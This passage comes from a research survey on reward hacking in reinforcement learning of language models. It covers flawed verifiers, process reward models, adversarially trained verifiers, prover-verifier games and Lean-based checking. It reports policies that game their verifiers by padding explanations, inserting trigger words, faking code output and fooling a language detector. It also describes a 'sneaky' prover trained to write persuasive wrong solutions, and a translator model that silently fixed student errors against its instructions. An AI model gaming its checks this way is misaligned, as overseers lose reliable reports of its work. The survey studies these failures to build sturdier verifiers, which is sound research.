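Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps on each verifier, using a simplified form of GRPO. They logged the exact score for every output but did not use it in training. They then tested the model on 96 requests under rules it had not trained on. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. Where a cell below has two figures, they come from two separate runs.

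| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a training signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
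| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 |

(These audit figures use the rules from training. An earlier audit with one fixed set of rules gave almost the same selection error for sufficiency, 0.208, and 0.504 for outcome only.)

Training on the exact score raised the policy's average to 0.871. Training on the sufficiency verifier lowered it to 0.667 in the first run, though the verifier scored it at 0.940. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and the verifier gave it 1.00 although its true score was 0.55. The explanations also became shorter,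 from 65 to 57 words in the first run, so a length check would have missed the padding.

The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error, but training with it hardly changed the policy. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy no learning signal.

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average true score after exact training minus the policy's own average true score. For the first sufficiency run, that is 0.871 − 0.667 = 0.204. This combines the 0.140 gain that exact training would have produced with the policy's 0.064 drop below its starting score. For the outcome-only verifier, nearly all of the 0.158 damage is missed gain.

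Noise was as harmful as failing to detect padding, with damage of 0.230 at 30% noise. But the verifier's own score was only 0.46 at the end of that run, so a developer would have noticed a problem. The sufficiency verifier's scores were near-perfect while the policy got worse, which makes an optimistic verifier more dangerous in practice even when the damage is the same.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, almost the same as with the exact score. However, there was only one run with the judge, and the two runs with the exact score differ by 0.067, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. The judge's task was also easy, because it only had to identify which features the text cited, and a program checked whether they were the right ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that have to decide for themselves whether reasoning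 is sound.

The signed gap also depends on which texts the judge scores. Its scores were too low on the test explanations, with a gap of −0.067, but it gave the untrained policy's own explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected reward hacking because of this overscoring.

### A formula for the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the 13 runs with flawed verifiers:

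damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps with a signal, meaning steps where the rewards in the group were not all equal. The constant β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.071, less than half of the actual 0.158. Predicting each run from the others gave an average error of 0.042.

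They conclude that an optimistic verifier does 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one when the same amount of misranking reaches the policy. Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

This difference depends on the factor u. Fitting the same runs with the selection error alone gives a slope of 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. Most of this is due to the outcome-only run, without which the optimistic slope is 1.01. An audit can't measure u, because u depends on how the policy behaves. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest estimating it from a short pilot run, although the values in their fit come from the full 150 steps. A pilot could overestimate u if a verifier's scores reach their maximum only later in training.

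### What held up in further runs

They then rewrote the training code in PyTorch, a different software framework, and repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times, varying the random seed, the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the length of the initial training. Some runs used another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. They had written down most of their predictions beforehand.

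The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. The policy trained on it always cited more features than the policy trained on the exact score. The recall-only verifier, tested once, did even more damage (0.122), and the coarse and stale verifiers again did little or none. So the audit correctly predicted which verifiers would lead to padding.

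The size of the damage did not replicate. It was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The table shows how the formula did in the first set of new runs.

| Verifier | Predicted damage | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Outcome only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Coarse | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Stale | 0.051 | −0.004 |

The formula also got the order wrong, since it predicted that the outcome-only verifier would do the most damage. The slope was still 3.2 times as steep for optimistic verifiers as for pessimistic ones, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

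Arunkumar and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision. In the seven new pairs of runs with Qwen3-4B, the policies trained on the exact score averaged 0.80 instead of 0.87, while those trained on the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.72 instead of 0.65. Each change accounts for about half of the difference in damage, but their causes are unclear.

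They also propose that a policy must be good enough at the task before it can exploit the verifier. With longer initial training, the damage for Phi-3.5-mini rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The idea is plausible, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so the increase could be due to chance. When they continued the weaker Phi runs to 300 steps, the damage was −0.011. The count of ten does not include this result.

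Failures can also come from the training method, and an audit of the verifier alone can't predict those. In an earlier version without a limit on the size of each update, one policy collapsed to 0.401 even with the exact score, and another collapsed to 0.083 with 15% noise.

All this evidence comes from small models that explain access decisions. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried 14 sets of real, public access rules. The audit gave similar results there, with a selection error of 0.165 for sufficiency. But the untrained model already scored 0.759, training changed little, and none of the damages was distinguishable from zero.

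With the real rules, the average true score also failed to reveal padding. On five sets that no policy had trained on, a policy that had learned to pad got the highest average, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, though the differences were within the margin of error. The policy cited nearly everything, but about 70% of what it cited was relevant, so padding lowered its score only slightly.

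### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's error rate does little to predict the harm it will do if the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers, and the researchers added errors of their choice to its verdicts.

Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed training but hardly affected final accuracy. The same was true when the verifier systematically rejected certain correct answers, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector.

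Systematically accepting wrong answers did more harm:

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Those close to the right number | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Those with the word "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Those with the word "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

The two words had different effects because policies that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up its output.

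Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of all outputs that contain a pattern t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

A* is the usual GRPO advantage, calculated with correct rewards. If C(t) is negative, outputs with the pattern tend to be worse than the others. When the pattern was common before training, a negative C(t) generally led to collapse and a positive one to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) tended to disappear.

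Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial error rate can wrongly predict which verifier will lead to worse results. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right number. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors, but it led to worse results. They suspect that the one-sided verifier taught the policy to aim too high or too low.

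The selection error, which Arunkumar and colleagues present as an answer to this problem, would fail in this case too. If a verifier gives only 0 or 1 and accepts every right answer, its selection error is half its false-positive rate, because each accepted wrong answer ties with a right one. So the one-sided verifier would have the lower selection error but still do more harm. The sign of the gap wouldn't show which verifier is more harmful either, because both are optimistic.

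Random noise only delayed training in one study but did serious damage in the other. However, 15% noise means something different in each. Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier could misread any of ten features, so it misread at least one in 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of explanations. Their training was also short, so a delay could look like damage. That might explain the result for 5% noise, but not the result for 15%, where the policy ended below its starting score.

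Using the correct verifier at one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm in the cases where accuracy had stopped improving. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

### Testing a verifier's code

When the verifier is a program, developers can look for bugs by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many unusual inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately flawed checkers for mathematics, software tool commands and code, and compared them with stricter versions. The flawed mathematics checker, for instance, took the first number in the text as the answer. The flawed checkers accepted 83% of the wrong outputs in mathematics, 87% in tool commands and 56% in code, while the strict ones accepted none. The strict checkers' perfect result is not surprising, because the test inputs targeted the bugs they fix.

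The existing tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the task's rules. The tool jsonschema rejected all 80 of its test inputs, only because it couldn't read any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting unreadable inputs separately from real rejections.

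Ray also searched for exploits by trying ready-made outputs, and found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 searches against the flawed mathematics checker. But two random draws would succeed about as often if three quarters of the available outputs were exploits, so the speed mostly reflects how common they were. A simple learning program that chose among such outputs earned an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its answers were correct. Ray did not train a language model, so it is unclear how quickly one would find the same bugs.

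### Judges that the policy never trained on

In mathematics, a program can check the trained policy's answers. Where no such check exists, a panel of other judges can grade the answers instead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. An LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

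The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as fulfilled since the previous check, and calculated how many of these the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The high starting values partly reflect ordinary mistakes by the weak judge, but the increase suggests that the policy learned to exploit those mistakes.

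A test before training ranked the two judges correctly but understated the difference between them. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge wrongly accepted about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one (10.3% versus 4.8%) and almost four times as many scientific ones (19.8% versus 5.5%). During training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge.

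The panel would have missed a second problem if it had graded only by the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or surplus text. The recall-only verifier had the same flaw, since it rewarded coverage and did not penalise padding. An independent measure therefore needs different criteria as well as different judges.

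Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, suggest a simple way to report the result. Both the training verifier and the panel score the policy at the start and the end of training, and the researchers calculate

share of the gain that transfers = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training verifier

A value of 1 means the panel's ratings show the whole gain, and a negative value means they are lower than before. In Tiwari and colleagues' run with the small Skywork PRM, the score rose by about 0.7 while accuracy rose by at most 0.04. If accuracy replaces the panel's ratings, the ratio is at most about 0.06.

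### Which tests work for step-level verifiers?

Selection error is easy to calculate for a PRM, but it counts only pairs of solutions that differ in true quality, so comparing a solution with its own padded copy is no use. A better test pairs a padded wrong solution with a plain correct one. The test also has to use the same aggregation rule as training, because padding affects the mean of the step scores much more than the minimum.

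The signed gap takes more care to compute, because PRMs don't all estimate the same thing. If a PRM judges whether steps are correct, developers can compare its average score with the share of steps that people marked correct. If it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, they would have to compare its average score with how often sampled continuations do so.

The conditional advantage also applies here, at least for problems with known answers. Developers could take a feature that a PRM tends to overrate, such as extreme brevity, and check whether the untrained policy's solutions with that feature are right more or less often than its others. Empty answers and endless repetition would probably be right less often. However, the check only works if the feature occurs in the policy's solutions before training, and some of the strangest features, such as "Happy Birthday.", probably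 don't.

Fuzzing can test the code around a PRM, which is ordinary software, but not the PRM's own reasoning. This code splits the solution into steps, combines the scores and calculates the reward. Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to write its whole solution as one step because of how this code calculated the baseline. Automatically generated solutions with no blank lines, a hundred blank lines or no text at all could reveal such problems before training.

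A good test result may not apply to every policy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that score whole answers, strongly predicted how well the models would choose the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. A PRM's accuracy can also change as the policy changes. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on outputs from both the start and the end of training. For a PRM, this means having people or a strong judge label steps that the trained policy wrote, since a fixed set such as ProcessBench contains none.

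## Can a verifier be made harder to mislead by training it against an opponent?

Training against an opponent can make a verifier better at catching plausible wrong steps. There is no good evidence yet that it helps against padding or confident wording, because these opponents are rewarded for making solutions wrong, not for making correct ones longer or more assertive.

The remedies so far mostly target known weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on answers cut off after one sentence, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* used misplaced steps, and Cheng and colleagues changed the aggregation rule. An opponent can keep looking for new weaknesses as the verifier improves.

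### A generator that makes correct steps wrong

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One copy, the generator, takes a correct step from a reference solution to a MATH problem and tries to make it wrong. In the pen problem, it might change "20 − 12 = 8" to "20 − 12 = 9". The other copy, the PRM, labels the new step correct or incorrect.

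| New step | PRM's label | Generator's payoff | PRM's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator gets a lower reward when it fails to introduce an error than when the PRM catches one. The two models' rewards are mostly opposed, but both models lose when the PRM rejects a step that is still correct.

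A program decides whether the new step is really wrong. It first checks that the step is between half and twice as long as the original, has a similar meaning according to an embedding model, and uses mostly the same characters. It then compares the step's formulas and values with those in the original and looks for faults such as division by zero, inconsistent units or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold.

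A step can differ from the original without being wrong, though. "12 + 5 = 17" is true but not equivalent to "20 − 12 = 8", so the program could count it as an error. That would be useful if the step were a distraction, but a valid step that takes another route could get the same label. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the program's labels.

Training alternates between the two models, updating one for five gradient steps while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training examples are original steps, and half are wrong steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of error.

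Two models that train against each other can go round in circles, so the method uses an "optimistic" update:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η × (2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

Here z stands for the weights of both models, F for their gradients and η for the learning rate. Subtracting the previous gradient dampens the swings. Without this update, the accuracy of a solver guided by the PRM fell from 85.2% to 79.2% on three benchmarks.

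Juneja and colleagues also give a proof that training converges to an equilibrium, where neither model could gain by changing alone. The proof relies on penalties for drifting from the starting models, but these penalties don't guarantee convergence in a game where both models can lose at once. In a footnote, the researchers say they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

The generator's errors became subtler. In a problem about a die whose numbers change after the first roll, it first miscounted the odd faces and later misread the rule for changing the numbers. By step 3,000, it calculated both conditional probabilities correctly but averaged them with equal weights, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

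### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems?

To test the PRM, Juneja and colleagues had it guide four language models that sampled up to five candidates per step. The strongest competing PRM, ReST-MCTS, was trained on labels from a tree search. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four language models.

| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (similar to the training data) | 89.3% | 88.5% |
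| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Training the verifier against an opponent helped on unfamiliar problems but not on familiar ones. On science questions, the gains over ReST-MCTS were 1.2 to 1.7 points.

The average gain in the table is 2.3 points, while the abstract reports 3.4. Some of the published averages must be wrong, because the two PRMs' averages for Gemma-3-27B differ by 12.6 points, but their scores differ by at most 6.4 points on any single benchmark. Juneja and colleagues use one of these averages to argue that PRMs trained on fixed data become less useful as solvers get stronger, so their argument has little support here.

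They also used the PRM to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO. The policy reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using outcome rewards alone. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. A similar combination led Gao and colleagues' policy to write over a hundred empty steps. The high accuracy makes a similar collapse unlikely here, but the paper doesn't report how many steps the policy wrote, so some padding is possible.

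### What the opponent leaves out

A PRM trained against a generator can only learn from the errors that generator makes. Juneja and colleagues' PRM accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. It also accepted a use of Jensen's inequality outside the range where the function is concave. The researchers suspect that the generator rarely produces errors of this kind.

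The training includes no padding. The generator replaces a step but never adds one, and it loses a point if the result is still correct, so the PRM is not trained on restatements.

The generator may learn that confident wording, such as "clearly", makes a wrong step more convincing. If that wording then appears mostly in wrong steps, the PRM could learn to penalise the wording itself. It would then catch more errors but also mark down correct steps that sound confident.

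*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) provides the closest separate test, on reward models that score whole answers. It swaps words in rejected answers to see whether their scores rise, and in another test it injects sentences into preferred answers. Juneja and colleagues report no such test for their PRM.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

An earlier form of this idea is the prover-verifier game. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the game to try to make solutions easy for people to check. They trained a large language model from the GPT-4 family to play two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier, while the "sneaky" prover earns them for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier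 scores the whole solution, not individual steps.

Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average for its group. The reward is then

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role,
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role,
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all earlier provers and started again. To test the verifiers, they trained separate attackers with three rewards. With each round, the attackers needed more training to find a weakness. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all three for 8,000 training steps after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

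A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

Human reviewers, who had 45 seconds per solution, also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. They got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

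Another reward, which put correctness before persuasion, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues think the two provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without judging correctness. Juneja and colleagues' setup has a similar risk, because the correct steps come from reference solutions and the wrong ones from the generator. Their PRM's gains with other solvers suggest it learned more than the generator's style.

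*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to single steps. A sneaky generator alters a correct step, and a critic writes a short assessment of it. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. A language model checks whether the altered step is wrong by continuing several times from each version. The step counts as wrong only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original succeed and none from the altered version do.

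This rule could catch a true but misleading step, such as adding the price of the notebook, if the step makes every continuation fail. It also ignores harmless remarks, so the critic isn't trained on padding here either. Over two rounds of reinforcement learning, the critic's average accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The game worked best when the two sides were evenly matched, so Chen and colleagues paired an updated generator with an older critic.

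### Why a fixed verifier falls behind

A policy in training shifts towards whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier's error rate can rise even if the verifier doesn't change. Suppose it accepts 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, and 80% of the policy's errors are obvious at first. It then accepts 20% of all errors. Suppose also that each round of training reweights the two kinds of error in proportion to how often the verifier accepts them. After one round, subtle errors go from 20% to 60% of the total, and the verifier accepts 40% of all errors. After another round, it accepts 55%.

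The lay summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives a similar reason: as solvers improve, their remaining errors get harder to spot.

Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training a prover only on the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then training a new verifier on the prover's solutions and repeating the process. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse with each round. Updating the verifier therefore helped, but human reviewers didn't find the resulting solutions clearly easier to judge.

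Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, update the verifier and the policy in turn. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on the grade alone, so it could earn full marks for a correct grade even if it invented the problems. They added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade. Apart from a check on the format, the reward became

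reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s′ is the verifier's grade, s is the expert's and m is the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the grades. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and the rating, so the verifier may partly have learned to please it.

As the policy improved, Shao and colleagues needed labels for harder proofs. They had the verifier analyse each proof many times and kept the lowest grade if enough of the analyses that gave it passed the meta-verifier. If no analysis found a genuine problem, they counted the proof as correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. But if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof is labelled correct and trains the next verifier to miss the error too.

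Human experts judged that the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the verifier was evidently good enough to guide it to those solutions. But no comparison run used a fixed verifier, so it's unclear how much updating the verifier contributed.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test of second-level checking in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on university-level proofs. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a test set. When a meta-verifier also compared the verifier's reasons with those of experts, the rejection rate rose to 72.1%, and the verifier accepted slightly more valid proofs. The test set has only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections is fewer than five proofs.

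There is still a good case for checking a model's reasons for rejecting a proof. On a larger set, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs but gave a sound reason only 55.1% of the time.

Kong and colleagues also accept a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had made independent mistakes on every proof, they would have accepted only about 19% of valid proofs. The checks therefore mostly agree, even when they are wrong, and repeating them can't remove the mistakes they share.

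Human help is another option. *VeriFine* (2026), a method for reasoning about the physical world, alternates between improving the policy and improving its judge, with people giving guidance when the judge becomes the bottleneck.

### Checking steps by computer

Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a small program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules. Neither confident comments nor true but useless steps can make it accept an invalid proof.

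The remaining problem is translating the question into Lean correctly. Lean can prove both 20 − 4 × 3 = 8 and 20 − (4 × 3 + 5) = 3, but only the first answers the question about Maya's change. If a language model includes the notebook when it translates the problem, Lean will accept the wrong solution.

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks undergraduate linear algebra proofs. Language models split a student's text into small claims, translate each one into a Lean statement and try to prove it. If every claim passes, the system checks whether the claims together prove the result. Another language model, which is not given the student's text, translates the Lean statements back into ordinary language so that the student can compare them with the original.

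Experts reviewed the steps of 137 proofs. The system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 wrong ones (19%). In 12 of these 40 cases, the language model had silently fixed the student's mistake, despite instructions to preserve it, so Lean checked a step that the student never wrote. For example, if a student left out a transpose, the matrix dimensions might no longer match and Lean couldn't read the statement, but the model would add the transpose in its translation.

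When the translation was faithful, the system was much more reliable. It accepted only one wrong step, which it had mistaken for a known fact and so never sent to Lean. It rejected 4% of the correct steps, sometimes because they were true but irrelevant and its library lacked the lemmas needed to prove them.

Other systems check the translation automatically. *HERMES* (2025) translates each Lean statement back into prose and has a language model compare it with the original step. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses Lean's verdicts as a training reward, includes a similar check. But a language model makes this comparison too, so wording could still influence the result.

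Wording also affects whether the translation works at all. Hu and Grechuk (2025) found in *StepProof* that small manual changes to a proof's text made it easier to formalise. *SAFE* lets the translating model decide that a step needs no check or is beyond what Lean can express. A policy trained on the verdicts might learn to write steps that qualify for this exemption.

Lean can also supply labels for an ordinary verifier. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had language models write 10,634 proofs in prose and Lean side by side, used Lean to label each step, and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that reads only the prose. It scored 72.8% on Hard2Verify, a set of difficult proofs, compared with 63.1% for the same model trained on PRM800K. It did worse on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions (74.9 versus 83.0).

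Some of the labels are probably wrong, because a sound step can fail in Lean for technical reasons. The researchers removed the types of failure where this was most common, but in the two largest types they kept, another language model judged 26 of 60 rejected steps to be sound. Unlike Lean, the trained verifier is a neural network that reads prose, so padding and confident wording could mislead it.
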